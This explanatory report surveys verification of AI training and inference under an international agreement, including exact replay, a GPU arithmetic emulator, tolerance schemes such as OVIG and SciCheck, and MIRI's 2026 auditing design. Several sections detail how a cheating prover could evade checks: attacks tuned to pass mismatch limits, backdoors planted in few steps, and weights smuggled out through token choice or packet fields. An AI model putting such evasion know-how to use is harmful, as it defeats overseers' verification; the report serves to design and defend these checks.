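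Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so in the simplest case the prover logs one extra whole number each time it runs a batch through the model. If the batch mixes new prompts with half-written answers, the prover also logs the length and status of each prompt and answer.

In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other prompts in a batch never affected the result, but with some software it does. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching, included one program that rounds to 8-bit integers on a scale it recalculates for each batch. That program's results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs. To replay a program like this, the verifier would need the whole batch.

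Exact replay can also expose cheating that an approximate comparison would miss. For example, a prover might add secret prompts to a batch and declare only the others. Cankaya measured how well a verifier could detect such changes by repeating the work on a different type of chip without emulation. Switching to different software for the attention layers produced differences about ten times as large as those from the change of chip alone, but changing the batch size produced differences only 1.08 times as large, so a verifier couldn't tell a hidden prompt from ordinary noise. An exact replay would catch the hidden prompt whenever it changed the order of addition. That won't always happen, since batch size had no effect on long prompts.

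Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

### How the emulator rebuilds a sum

The emulator was tested on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Some entries in its matrix products are sums of 9,728 terms. An A100 adds these terms eight at a time. At each step it lines up the eight terms and the running total with the largest of the nine numbers, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains.

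Cutting off digits before adding can give a different result from rounding the sum. For example, a chip that kept only whole numbers whenever the largest term was in the hundreds would calculate 512 + 0.7 + 0.7 as 512, although the exact sum, 513.4, rounds to 513. The running total also affects which digits the chip cuts off, so the emulator has to add the groups in the same order as the chip.

The kernel determines the order of arithmetic. Nvidia publishes the source code of its CUTLASS library, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. cuBLAS does have functions that identify the kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya used them to build a catalog of shapes and kernels for each type of chip, and found that each kernel in it follows one of four patterns of addition. Collecting the shapes that one model needs takes minutes.

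Differences also come from the special circuits Nvidia's chips use for exponentials and square roots, which can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the exponential circuit and saved the results in a 4 GB table. The emulator also has to copy the compiler's choices about when to round once and when to round twice.

*Hawkeye* imitates matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips in a similar way. It uses a series of tests to determine which way the chip rounds, how it treats numbers extremely close to zero, and in what order it adds. *Hawkeye* covers multiplications from training as well as inference, which makes it the nearest thing to an emulator for training replay, although matrix multiplication is only one part of a training step.

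### How often it matched and how slow it is

Qwen3-4B has 36 blocks, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Cankaya mostly tested individual parts. For a feed-forward part on an A100 with 8,000 tokens of input, the emulator predicted about 373 million intermediate numbers with every bit correct. For an attention part with 4,000 tokens, it predicted all 71 million correctly. It also matched a complete pass through the model on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

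The table gives the results for four input lengths: 100, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

| Chip | With CUTLASS | With cuBLAS and the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | All matched | All matched |
| L40S | All matched | All matched |
| H100 | All matched | 37.9% of the results of one multiplication differed at 100 tokens; the rest matched |

The H100 failure came from a family of closed kernels that the emulator doesn't yet imitate. Cankaya expects that researchers could work out the kernels' order of addition by testing them, as they have done for the chips' circuits.

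The emulator needs the catalog. Without it, 71% of its results for one multiplication at 256 tokens differed from those of cuBLAS on an L40 chip. Most of these errors were only one or two units in the last binary digit, so a check with a tolerance would have ignored them, but a comparison of hashes would have failed.

These results, from a small model on a single chip, show that the rounding is predictable in detail and that a verifier can predict it without the original hardware. The evidence for larger models is more indirect. Mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya repeated a run on the same hardware, even when he split them over several chips, but the emulator doesn't support them yet. After reading the code of one such model, he expects that emulating it would require no new kinds of arithmetic.

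Cankaya hasn't published a running time for the emulator. In his draft system design, he calls it a proof of concept that he did not optimize for speed, and he estimates how many processors an audit would need from the amount of arithmetic. Checking 3,200 sequences a day, each with 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Three large server processors could do that in a day at 60% of their top speed. He expects emulation to multiply the work by at least ten, which would require at least 30 processors.

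Cankaya's most demanding case has ten times as many sequences, each 100,000 tokens long. He estimates that it would take 275 processors before the overhead of emulation, but that figure seems to assume they run at top speed. At 60% of top speed, it would take about 460, or 4,600 with a tenfold overhead. A government could afford that, though it's well above the "tens to hundreds" he mentions elsewhere.

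The expert Baker and colleagues interviewed thought that imitating a chip would multiply the computation by 10,000, not ten. Cankaya's emulator reproduces only the results of the arithmetic, not everything that happens in the circuits, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers should time the emulator, because a verifier could emulate whole segments if the factor is ten, but only a few operations if it is 10,000.

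### Logging the rounding itself

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) had already made training runs match on different chips without modelling the chips. In its setting, a client pays a trainer to train a model, and an auditor later repeats the training on another type of chip. The trainer calculates in a more precise number format than the model needs and rounds each layer's output to a less precise one. Small differences between the chips' results usually disappear in the rounding, but they remain when the two results fall on opposite sides of a *rounding boundary*, the point halfway between two neighbouring values. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

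One of their examples adds 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds the sum to 16 bits. Adding in the order given produces 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before 13.162813 produces 23.3828125. The nearest 16-bit values are 23.375 and 23.390625, whose midpoint is exactly 23.3828125. The first sum is above the midpoint and rounds up to 23.390625. The second is at the midpoint, and the format's rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375, which makes the difference between the two results about 8,000 times larger than it was before rounding.

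Suppose the trainer got the first sum and the auditor the second. The trainer rounds up and logs "up". The auditor rounds down to 23.375. Because its unrounded sum was above 23.375 and the trainer rounded up, the auditor changes its result to 23.390625. The two results now match exactly, so the difference can't spread to the next layer.

But copying every decision would cause errors. If the trainer gets 23.3750019 and the auditor gets 23.3749981, both round to 23.375, but the trainer rounded down and the auditor rounded up. An auditor that copied "down" would move to the next value below and create a mismatch. So the trainer writes "ignore" unless its number is far enough from the rounded value. The basic threshold here is 0.0039, a quarter of the gap between neighbouring values. In the first case, the trainer logged the direction because its number was 0.0078 away.

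Srivastava and colleagues tested the method with 64-bit calculations rounded to 32 bits. On Nvidia's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti chips, they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. With the logs, every pair of chips produced identical weights, which rounding alone did not achieve. The method increased the trainer's time by 20% to 40% and the auditor's by 30% to 70%.

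The main drawback was storage. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte. After compression, the logs for one training step took 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2. At that rate, the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would fill 7 TB, a lot for such a small model. A GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so at the same rate per token, a run on 400 billion tokens, like Open-1B's, would need about 14 PB, and a larger model would need more. Nearly all of this storage is wasted, since the auditor had to correct at most about 25 numbers per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need.

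The scheme would also slow training for developers of large models, who mostly use 16-bit or smaller formats, because AI chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic. It could work with 32-bit calculations rounded to 16 bits, as in the example, but the experiments didn't test that version.

A dishonest trainer could also use the log to steer the model by choosing the direction it prefers whenever the auditor's number is close to a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited threat because such cases are rare and the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. But 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run. Each choice changes a number very slightly, and Srivastava and colleagues leave open what an attacker could do with them. The emulator gives the trainer no such choices, because the recorded properties allow only one correct answer.

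### From inference to training

An emulator for training would also have to imitate the *backward pass*, which calculates the gradient. Its matrix multiplications have different shapes, so the catalog would need new entries and perhaps new patterns of addition. Some common kernels pose a harder problem because they add results in the order they arrive. Cankaya found such additions in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention layers, and in some kernels for normalization layers. The order depends on factors such as memory delays and the chip's temperature, so an emulator can't reproduce it from a list of software versions.

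The prover would have to replace these kernels, so it wouldn't be entirely free to choose how it computes. FlashAttention-3 has a setting that fixes the order of arithmetic. Rounding logs could work with the original kernels, because they record how each number was rounded rather than what caused the difference.

The optimizer should be easier to emulate because Adam updates each weight separately. There is no long sum to rebuild, only square roots and divisions like those the emulator already handles. But developers often shrink the gradient when its overall size is too large, and computing that size requires a sum over every weight in the model.

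Sums across chips need the most new work. Cankaya's emulator imitates one chip, so someone would have to map the communication software that adds up the gradients, as Cankaya did for cuBLAS. Srivastava and colleagues also leave distributed training to future work.

Emulating training would also take more computation than emulating inference, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token and one step covers far more text than one answer. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 60 million tokens per step. With a tenfold overhead, a thousand of the processors in Cankaya's estimate would need about six hours to emulate one step and 26 days to emulate a 100-step segment. If every chip hashed its own gradient before the cluster summed the gradients, a verifier could check smaller pieces by emulating one chip's share of a step and checking part of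 the sum separately.

### The objection that exactness depends on everything

When Cankaya posted his system design on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter objected that recording a few properties is far from enough for exact replay. Every part of the software has to behave identically, including the communication between chips, the data loading, and the compiler's automatic search for the fastest kernel. Much of this code belongs to vendors, so a developer can't make it deterministic, and any update could break the match without warning. The parties would have to freeze all the software or keep testing it forever. The commenter expected this to slow honest work as much as forbidden work and drive both to unmonitored chips.

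Cankaya replied that his tests showed inference is normally deterministic when the hardware and software stay the same, and that developers such as DeepSeek want determinism anyway because it makes training more stable. The tests in *Signed but Steerable* mostly support him. Repeated runs in PyTorch were identical, and the results changed only with the batch size or the processor. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) instead treats variation as intrinsic to commercial chips and software, even between repeated runs on one chip. That is true of kernels that add numbers in the order they arrive, but developers can often choose other kernels.

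The commenter accepted the point about inference but still argued that training is harder, because it isn't deterministic by default and each step depends on the one before. Replaying training in segments mostly deals with the dependence between steps, but the lack of determinism is a serious problem for now. Cankaya told another reader that verifying inference and verifying training are "different beasts", and that it probably makes sense to start with inference.

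The part of the objection about updates applies mainly to the emulator. If the verifier replays on the same type of chip, the prover can save a complete copy of the software it used, so later updates don't matter. But someone has to adapt the emulator whenever an update changes the order of addition, and the verifier would do most of that work, not the developer.

Custom kernels make this harder. Cankaya argues that revealing the order of addition gives away almost no trade secrets, but his experience is with cuBLAS, which anyone can use. Developers who write their own kernels, as DeepSeek does, might not want a rival to study those kernels.

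For training, the emulator's most practical use may be to check the replay hardware. The verifier could replay a segment on the prover's type of chip, then emulate a few randomly chosen operations, rather than the whole segment, on a processor it trusts. If a hidden function in the chip had altered any of those operations, the chip's results would differ from the emulator's.

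## OVIG, SciCheck and Training Witnesses: how large a mismatch to accept

When exact replay isn't possible, the parties have to agree on a tolerance, and Cankaya warns that a covert adversary can exploit whatever differences they accept. How much the adversary gains depends on what the verifier measures and how it sets the limit. Three projects from 2026 handle this differently. *OVIG* and *SciCheck* set limits for inexact replays. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that replay is exact but allows a small difference when testing its *fingerprints*, short summaries of the model's weights.

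| | *OVIG* | *SciCheck* | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | Gradients at the end of the segment | End weights, relative to how far they moved | Fingerprint, optimizer state and one random weight |
| Limit | Three times the largest honest differences | Ten times the largest honest error | None for replay; about 1 part in 100,000 in the fingerprint tests |
| Models | Parts of four existing models with up to 4 billion weights | Three small networks with up to 500,000 weights | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights |
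| Chips | Nine types from Nvidia and one from AMD | Nvidia H100 for the cost measurements | Nvidia A100 and H100, at most two at a time |

### What each method measures

Like Choi and colleagues, *SciCheck* divides the replay error by how far the weights moved. With W₀ as the start weights, W as the declared end weights and W′ as the replayed ones, the result is

e = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W′ − W₀‖

A perfect match gives e = 0. If the prover skipped the segment and declared the start weights as the end weights, e = 1.

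A single distance like this can hide tampering that affects only a few numbers. Suppose a million numbers each differ by 1 unit in an honest replay, so the distance is √1,000,000 = 1,000. If tampering raises one difference to 300, the distance rises only to about 1,044, which would still fall within a limit that has a reasonable safety margin.

*OVIG* therefore limits the whole spread of differences. After replaying the segment, the verifier calculates the gradient at both the replayed and the declared end weights, using the same batch and chip. It ranks the differences between the two gradients by size and checks 23 percentiles, each against its own limit. The 100th percentile is the largest difference, which in the example would have jumped from 1 to 300. The team chose gradients because operations such as clipping can shrink the traces that tampering leaves in the weights.

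The verifier can check 200,000 randomly chosen gradient entries out of 24.9 million, which takes 0.04 seconds instead of 7.3. But if only one entry were altered, the sample would include it only 0.8% of the time.

Before and after every training step, Liu and Sharma's system uses fixed random numbers to combine the weights in each row of a weight matrix into a few weighted sums, then records a hash of the results. With ten sums per row, a change must alter at least 11 weights in a row to leave all ten sums the same. After recording a step, the system randomly decides whether to replay it, with a probability of 1% in the experiments. The replay must reproduce the recorded hash, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

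The replay runs immediately on the trainer's own chips, so nobody has to store or move checkpoints for it. For a model with 2 billion weights on two H100s, the system added at most 19% to the training time. But the verifier has to trust a program that runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble this program to make it hard to alter. An AI agent they asked to forge a record failed after eight hours, but that is weak evidence of what a state's intelligence service could do.

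### Setting the limit from honest runs

*OVIG* sets its limits before the provider starts work by replaying a few honest segments on several types of chip and recording the largest difference for each gradient entry. The limits are three times the percentiles of these largest differences. Honest differences are usually largest early in training, so limits set then cause few false alarms later. But they also give a cheater more room late in the run, which the parties could reduce by recalibrating periodically.

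To set its limit, a *SciCheck* verifier trains its own model with the declared recipe, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest e by ten. This worked well for two of the three types of network. The third, a small image classifier, used operations that don't always give the same bits, and its limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across verifiers. A limit of 0.84 would accept end weights that miss by 84% of the distance the model moved.

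One partly invented segment passed because its verifier used a loose limit. The trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps and skipped the rest, which gave an e of 0.58, below the limit of 0.65.

A limit taken from one verifier's run also depends on chance. In the main experiment, three of 45 honest runs of the medium-sized image classifier failed the replay check, but none failed when new verifiers repeated the calibration.

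Because the verifier does its own run, the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, which rules it out for the largest models. Calibrating on a few segments, as in *OVIG*, is much more practical. But *OVIG* tested this only when training parts of existing models, and the differences between honest runs may follow a different pattern in pretraining.

### What a cheat can achieve below the limit

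The forged proof-of-learning records of 2021 and 2022 passed the replay check and took less work to produce than honest training. *OVIG* links this weakness to generous limits on the distance between weights. Longer segments make the problem worse because differences between honest runs build up and the limit has to allow for them.

To measure the effect, the team simulated an attacker that knows the limit. At each step the attacker adds a little of a second gradient, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer of the attacker's choice:

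G_attack = G_normal + λ · G_target

The attack uses the largest λ that still passes the check. The targets were 100 examples that the model had answered correctly by the narrowest margins. A 100-step attack with no check changed 86% of Qwen3-4B's targeted answers. The table shows the attacker's success when the verifier limits the distance between the end weights, as in proof-of-learning.

| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
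|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

When the limit was set on gradients, the attack failed every time at all of these lengths. The gradient check also caught every instance of four cruder forms of cheating, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and using less precise numbers. In single-step segments, the differences these four produced averaged at least 700 times the limit.

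The targeted attack would hardly show up in ordinary tests of the finished model. After a 10,000-step run in which the attacker planted ten errors, ResNet-152's accuracy was 93.06% instead of 93.14%. An attacker that had to pass Choi and colleagues' memorization test still changed 86% of the targeted answers, which makes that test less reassuring as a low-compute check on every segment.

The gradient results are the best evidence so far that a tolerance can be both usable and tight, but they cover a limited set of attacks and leave out those aimed at the optimizer state, which takes up 8 of the 14 bytes per weight in the large-model checkpoints described earlier. *SciCheck* doesn't test forgeries designed to pass a replay. It also doesn't yet require the segments to join up, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

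Many of the cheats that passed in these studies did so because the verifier replayed too few segments, not because the mismatch limit was too loose. *SciCheck* caught every run in which the trainer altered gradients throughout or corrupted the training labels. When trainers fabricated only 10% of a run, 31% to 47% of the runs passed, nearly always because none of the ten replayed segments was fabricated. Replaying 29 segments would catch about 95% of such runs.

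Liu and Sharma replay 1% of steps, so a trainer whose false steps can be detected only by replay has a 0.99^k probability of escaping if k steps are false. That probability is 5% for 300 false steps and 90% for ten. In their tests, the system caught nearly all additions of undeclared text large enough to corrupt a model, but Liu and Sharma spread the text evenly over the run. A trainer that put the same text into a few steps would be more likely to escape.

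*SciCheck* also has a cheaper screen that needs no replay. The trainer reports statistics about the gradient at each step, including

η = m² / (m² + σ²)

where m is the average of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. If a trainer reverses the sign of a random fraction s of the entries, η falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, which is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%. The screen rejects a run whose average η is below 40% of the verifier's own, so it would miss many of the milder attacks. A trainer could also pass by reporting statistics copied from an honest run, so the verifier still has to replay segments.

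Verifying agent workflows is a different problem from verifying training, but it also requires a limit on acceptable mismatch. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested a chain of programs in which a language model answers questions. Honest answers vary in wording, so a verifier repeats the question several times and accepts the declared answer if its median distance in meaning from the repeated answers is below a limit. A fixed limit accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that belonged to different questions. But with five repetitions, invented answers to the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials.

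More repetitions didn't help, because they only measured more precisely a distance that the limit already allowed. When Alimoğlu instead based each question's limit on how much its repetitions varied, the check caught 19 of the 29 invented answers. The best fixed limit that also rejected no honest answers caught nine. Training replay varies less, since the data and random seed are fixed, but replaying a false segment ten times still won't expose it if its error is below the limit. Setting each segment's limit from several replays of it might help there too.

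### Why the test for inference does not carry over

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a corresponding test for inference. A language model gives each possible next token a score. In a common sampling method, a program adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the random seed can recreate the noise and calculate

gap = (highest total) − (total for the provider's token)

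The gap is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time. Rounding occasionally changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is picked, but using the wrong model or settings produces more and larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware. With 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits.

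The limit still depends on what counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs on both A100 and H200 chips, they found it harder to detect a small change in how randomly a 30-billion-parameter model chose its tokens. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that the test wrongly flagged honest 4-bit models when the reference used full precision. Once the reference also used 4 bits, the false alarms disappeared and the test still caught every malicious model.

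Training lacks several features that make this test work. In the test, the verifier feeds the provider's own text into the model, so it checks each token after the same preceding text and an early difference can't build up. In a training replay, an early difference can build up unless the verifier loads a declared checkpoint before every step, which would require the prover to keep every checkpoint. For a million-step run that trains 24.9 million weights, *OVIG* estimates that these checkpoints would take up 90.6 TiB, compared with 46.5 GiB for a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

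Picking a token also discards most rounding differences, because a tiny change in the scores rarely changes which token is picked. Training instead carries the differences forward in the weights. Averaging works well against a provider that uses the wrong model for every answer, but a trainer can plant a backdoor in a few steps, which would barely affect the average for a whole run.

### How often honest work fails

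Even if only one honest segment in 10,000 fails, a verifier that checks 3,000 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9999^3,000). To reduce this to 1%, the parties would need a method that fails only about one honest segment in 300,000.

The measured rates are much higher. Before *OVIG* tripled its limits, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed. It then applied the tripled limits to layers, datasets, text lengths and chips other than those it had calibrated on. On average, 0.055% of honest segments failed, and the highest rate was 1.1%, after a change from mathematics problems to general instructions. At the average rate, checking 3,000 segments would give an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. *SciCheck*'s full set of checks rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs and none of the honest runs of the other two networks.

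Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes if replay is exact, but they report no measured false-alarm rate. To save memory, their program recovers a step's start weights by subtracting the update from the end weights. Because of rounding, the subtraction doesn't always give back the original number, as in the earlier example with 100,000,000 + 1. Measuring the false-alarm rate would show whether this matters in practice.

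Proving that a method is good enough also takes a lot of replay. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one honest segment in 10,000 fails, researchers would need to replay about 30,000 honest segments without a failure. That is ten times the number of segments in the example inspection, and ten times the number of steps *OVIG* tested in each setting.

### When a segment fails

A mismatch alone doesn't show that the prover cheated. A chip could have made an error in the original run or the replay, the software could have a bug, or the records could be incomplete. Alimoğlu found such a case in agent workflows. Two honest answers to one question scored 0.95 apart, well above the eventual limit of about 0.61, because the program had picked up settings from the computer it was running on.

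Commercial schemes can penalise a failure without explaining it. Under *OVIG*, a provider that fails any sampled segment loses its fee and pays a penalty from its deposit. Let R be the fee, L the penalty, d the chance of catching a cheat, and f the chance of a false alarm. Honesty pays if

(d − f)(R + L) > C + (1 − d)V

where C is what cheating saves in computing costs and V is the extra value of a cheat that nobody catches. A company can treat the occasional false alarm as a business cost. A state accused of breaking an agreement on AI can't do that so easily. The scheme also relies on a committee with an honest majority, which two rival states don't have.

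Two states would therefore need the kind of agreed investigation that Cankaya recommends. Repeat tests are a good first step because they reveal no new secrets. The table shows how these tests could narrow down the cause.

| Result of repeat tests | Likely causes | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Replays on one type of chip differ by more than the limit | A faulty chip, or kernels that add in order of arrival | Change the chip or kernels and repeat |
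| Replays agree on one type of chip but not on another | Different rounding, or tampered hardware | Find the first operation that differs and emulate it |
| All replays agree, but the declared result is different | Cheating, an error in the original run, or incomplete records | Find the first false step and disclose more records |

Repeat tests can't settle the last case, because a one-off chip error from months ago and a deliberate change both leave a declared result that no machine can reproduce. If the prover hashed the training state at every step, the parties could find the step where the difference arose. The prover could then disclose that step's data, the error logs of the chips involved, and some neighbouring segments. A random error would probably look different from a change that pushes the model in a useful direction, but this would need testing. The parties could also compare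 how often the prover blames chip errors with how often such chips normally fail.

Wider disclosure is risky because a verifier could use false alarms to get at the prover's secrets. The agreement would have to specify which test results justify asking for more records and who may see them.

It would also need a rule for combining repeated tests. Suppose a manipulated segment is close enough to the limit to pass 30% of replays. It would be accepted 66% of the time if the rule required one pass in three replays, but only 22% of the time if it required two. For an honest segment that fails one replay in 10,000, either rule would almost eliminate false alarms if the failures were independent, but neither would work if a bug affected every replay.

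Missing records raise a similar problem. In Alimoğlu's protocol, a record that misses the deadline has the same consequence as a mismatch, although nobody can tell whether the prover refused, the network failed, or the verifier made a mistake. Signed receipts for requests and deliveries would help distinguish these cases.

### What a tolerance standard would have to specify

A standard would have to settle these questions before a disputed result gives either side a reason to argue for a particular answer. It would need to cover:

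- the quantity compared, the exact formula, and how many entries the verifier samples;
- the length of a segment, since a limit suited to one step may be far too strict or too loose for 2,000;
- the type and number of chips, the software, the number format and the batch size to which the limit applies;
- how the parties measure honest variation, including who does it, at which stages of training, on how many segments, and with what safety margin;
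- the highest acceptable rate of false alarms;
- the largest effect that an undetected change may have on the model, tested by attackers who know the limit;
- what happens after a failed test or a missing record.

*OVIG* offers a way to combine several of these. The parties set maximums for the false-alarm rate and for the effect of the strongest known attack, then choose the longest segment that stays below both. A new attack would require shorter segments or a different test, so the standard would need a procedure for updates.

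The limit has to be set before the run starts. Alimoğlu's protocol commits the measure, the limit and a description of the computing environment together with each result, but it can't prove that the prover chose them before it knew the result. Two governments could solve this by signing the rules in advance. Since each would be both prover and verifier, neither would have much reason to insist on a limit that its own honest runs would often fail.

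*OVIG*, *SciCheck*, and Liu and Sharma each use their own rules, and it is unclear whether any standards body has started work on a common set. None of the three measured honest variation in pretraining on thousands of chips, so their results can't be used to set the limits for the runs an agreement would cover.

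## MIRI's 2026 design: where a rival's training could be replayed

A tolerance is useful only if both sides accept the computers that run the replay. The verifier must be able to trust the result, and the prover must be sure that the computers won't leak its secrets. If either side builds the computers, the other has a reason to distrust them. Shavit's design needed a cluster that both sides trust, but he left open how two rivals could build one.

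The most detailed public answer is the draft system design that Cankaya wrote for MIRI in 2026, which is meant to work without any computer that both sides trust. He assumes that each side is a government working with all of its country's companies and has the best hacking skills in the world. He asks for corrections throughout and ends many sections with questions for specialists in security, engineering or international policy, so parts of the design will probably change.

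### Each side brings its own computers

Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to the obvious solution, a chip that both sides have inspected, because inspection could miss sabotage. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only its *dopants*, the trace impurities that determine how its transistors behave. This adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

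Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. One system built for this, CIVET, analyses radiation readings on simple hardware with jointly written software and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. But after three decades of work, he writes, researchers have built no electronics that both sides trust except extremely simple chips. Repeating a training step requires far more complicated computers than analysing a radiation reading does.

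In his design, each party therefore trusts only its own computers. The parts that both must trust can't compute anything. An *optical splitter* is a set of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one fiber continues into two. Splitters let each side watch what the other's computers send without being able to change it. A *data diode* lets a signal through in only one direction. Both sides can examine these parts under a microscope, or pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory. Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that this leaves only physics and basic cryptography to trust.

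### One challenge from start to finish

Cankaya follows one question that a customer sends to a language model. The question enters the data center through a cable with a network tap, which receives it only as a stream of data. The tap hashes the stream in groups of *packets*, the small pieces in which networks send data, and sends the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover the same hashes. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

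The prover keeps the original data, or enough information to recreate it, and writes a *manifest* that lists which hashes belong to which work. For example, the manifest might label one range of hashes as the answer to a particular request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, but can use it to decide what to check.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them through a data diode into the auditing environment, an isolated set of computers inside the prover's site. The environment contains at least three small clusters, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. The clusters use different hardware and software from different suppliers, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

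The prover supplies the data behind the chosen hashes and the details that determine rounding, such as the chip model and batch size. Splitters deliver the same input to every cluster. Each cluster rebuilds the files from the packets, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and repeats the declared calculation. To replay a training step, a cluster would need the starting checkpoint and the batches instead of a customer's question. Each cluster then checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

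The clusters compare their conclusions, and a verdict goes out only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes the verifier sent in. If they find a problem, it may point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier's cluster could still hide information in the exact timing or brightness of its light signal. The prover's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, and can release the message at a random time. Since the prover could use this equipment to change the message, another splitter returns a copy to the cluster that sent it.

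An audit can fail in three ways:

- The prover can't produce data that match a hash, in which case it has failed the challenge.
- The data match, but the replay gives a different result. Either the prover's account was false or something went wrong technically, so the parties have to investigate.
- The clusters disagree with each other. No verdict leaves, and the parties have to investigate this too.

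The last rule stops the prover from using its own cluster to escape a bad verdict. But it also requires honest clusters to reliably produce the same verdict, which is hard if they round differently. If the replay allowed a tolerance for these differences, the clusters could still produce different verdicts on any segment close to the limit. Cankaya therefore wants exact replay, either on the original type of chip or with his emulator. He would replace the auditing environment with cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

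Keeping the original data also lets the verifier check old records again with better software, so a cheater would have to prepare for tests that don't exist yet.

### How to use a chip without trusting it

Each cluster needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for even the party supplying them to secure fully. Cankaya would divide each cluster into an *instructor* and an *executor*. The instructor is a small device simple enough for its owner to check thoroughly. The executor is an ordinary AI chip that nobody has to trust.

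The instructor receives both the inputs and the prover's declared result, but forwards only the inputs to the executor. The executor runs the calculation and returns its answer, which the instructor compares with the declared result.

Suppose the prover declares that a training step used harmless data when it actually used forbidden data. A sabotaged executor that had the declared end weights could return them without calculating anything. It can't do this if it receives only the start weights and the harmless data. Running the step correctly on those inputs gives end weights that differ from the declared ones, which exposes the false declaration.

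Baker and colleagues raised the risk that the prover's type of chip could have hidden functions. With an instructor in charge, the verifier could still replay training on that type of chip.

Withholding the answer still leaves a risk, because the prover supplies the inputs and could hide a message in them. Even without the end weights, a short instruction to train on some extra examples might be enough for a sabotaged chip to repeat the cheat and reach the false result. The other clusters' results would expose the cheat unless their chips had the same hidden function, and spot checks with the emulator might also catch it.

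### The tap so far

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a tap for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world, but they have not built it. The only speed they report for their own work comes from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion bits per second, about 2,600 times as much.

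Python is slow, so this is only weak evidence against the design. Other groups have built equipment that does similar work at 100 billion bits per second, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. But nobody has shown that the parts work together when each side is trying to deceive the other.

The tap has to do more than hash the data, because a sender can hide messages in the packets' address labels. For instance, a computer that opens a connection can choose its own *port number*. A choice between two port numbers carries one bit, so 1,000 connections a second could carry about 10 MB a day. The tap overwrites such fields with random numbers. If either side chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages of its own. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, a or b, before either reveals it, and the tap uses

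r = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The tap also holds packets back for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much a cheating prover could still smuggle out. By faking hardware failures partway through answers, it could send about 1,000 bits a day from a data center with 200,000 chips. It could send far more through the wording of the answers. If the verifier's replay tolerates small rounding differences, the prover can sometimes choose between two likely words, which carries about 0.1 bits per token. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

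200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the prover controls all the answers. It is still a strong argument for exact replay, which would leave the prover almost no choice of words. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, accepts some uncertainty and tries to limit it. The prover has to show that a permitted calculation would have predicted a randomly chosen output well, and the better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message.

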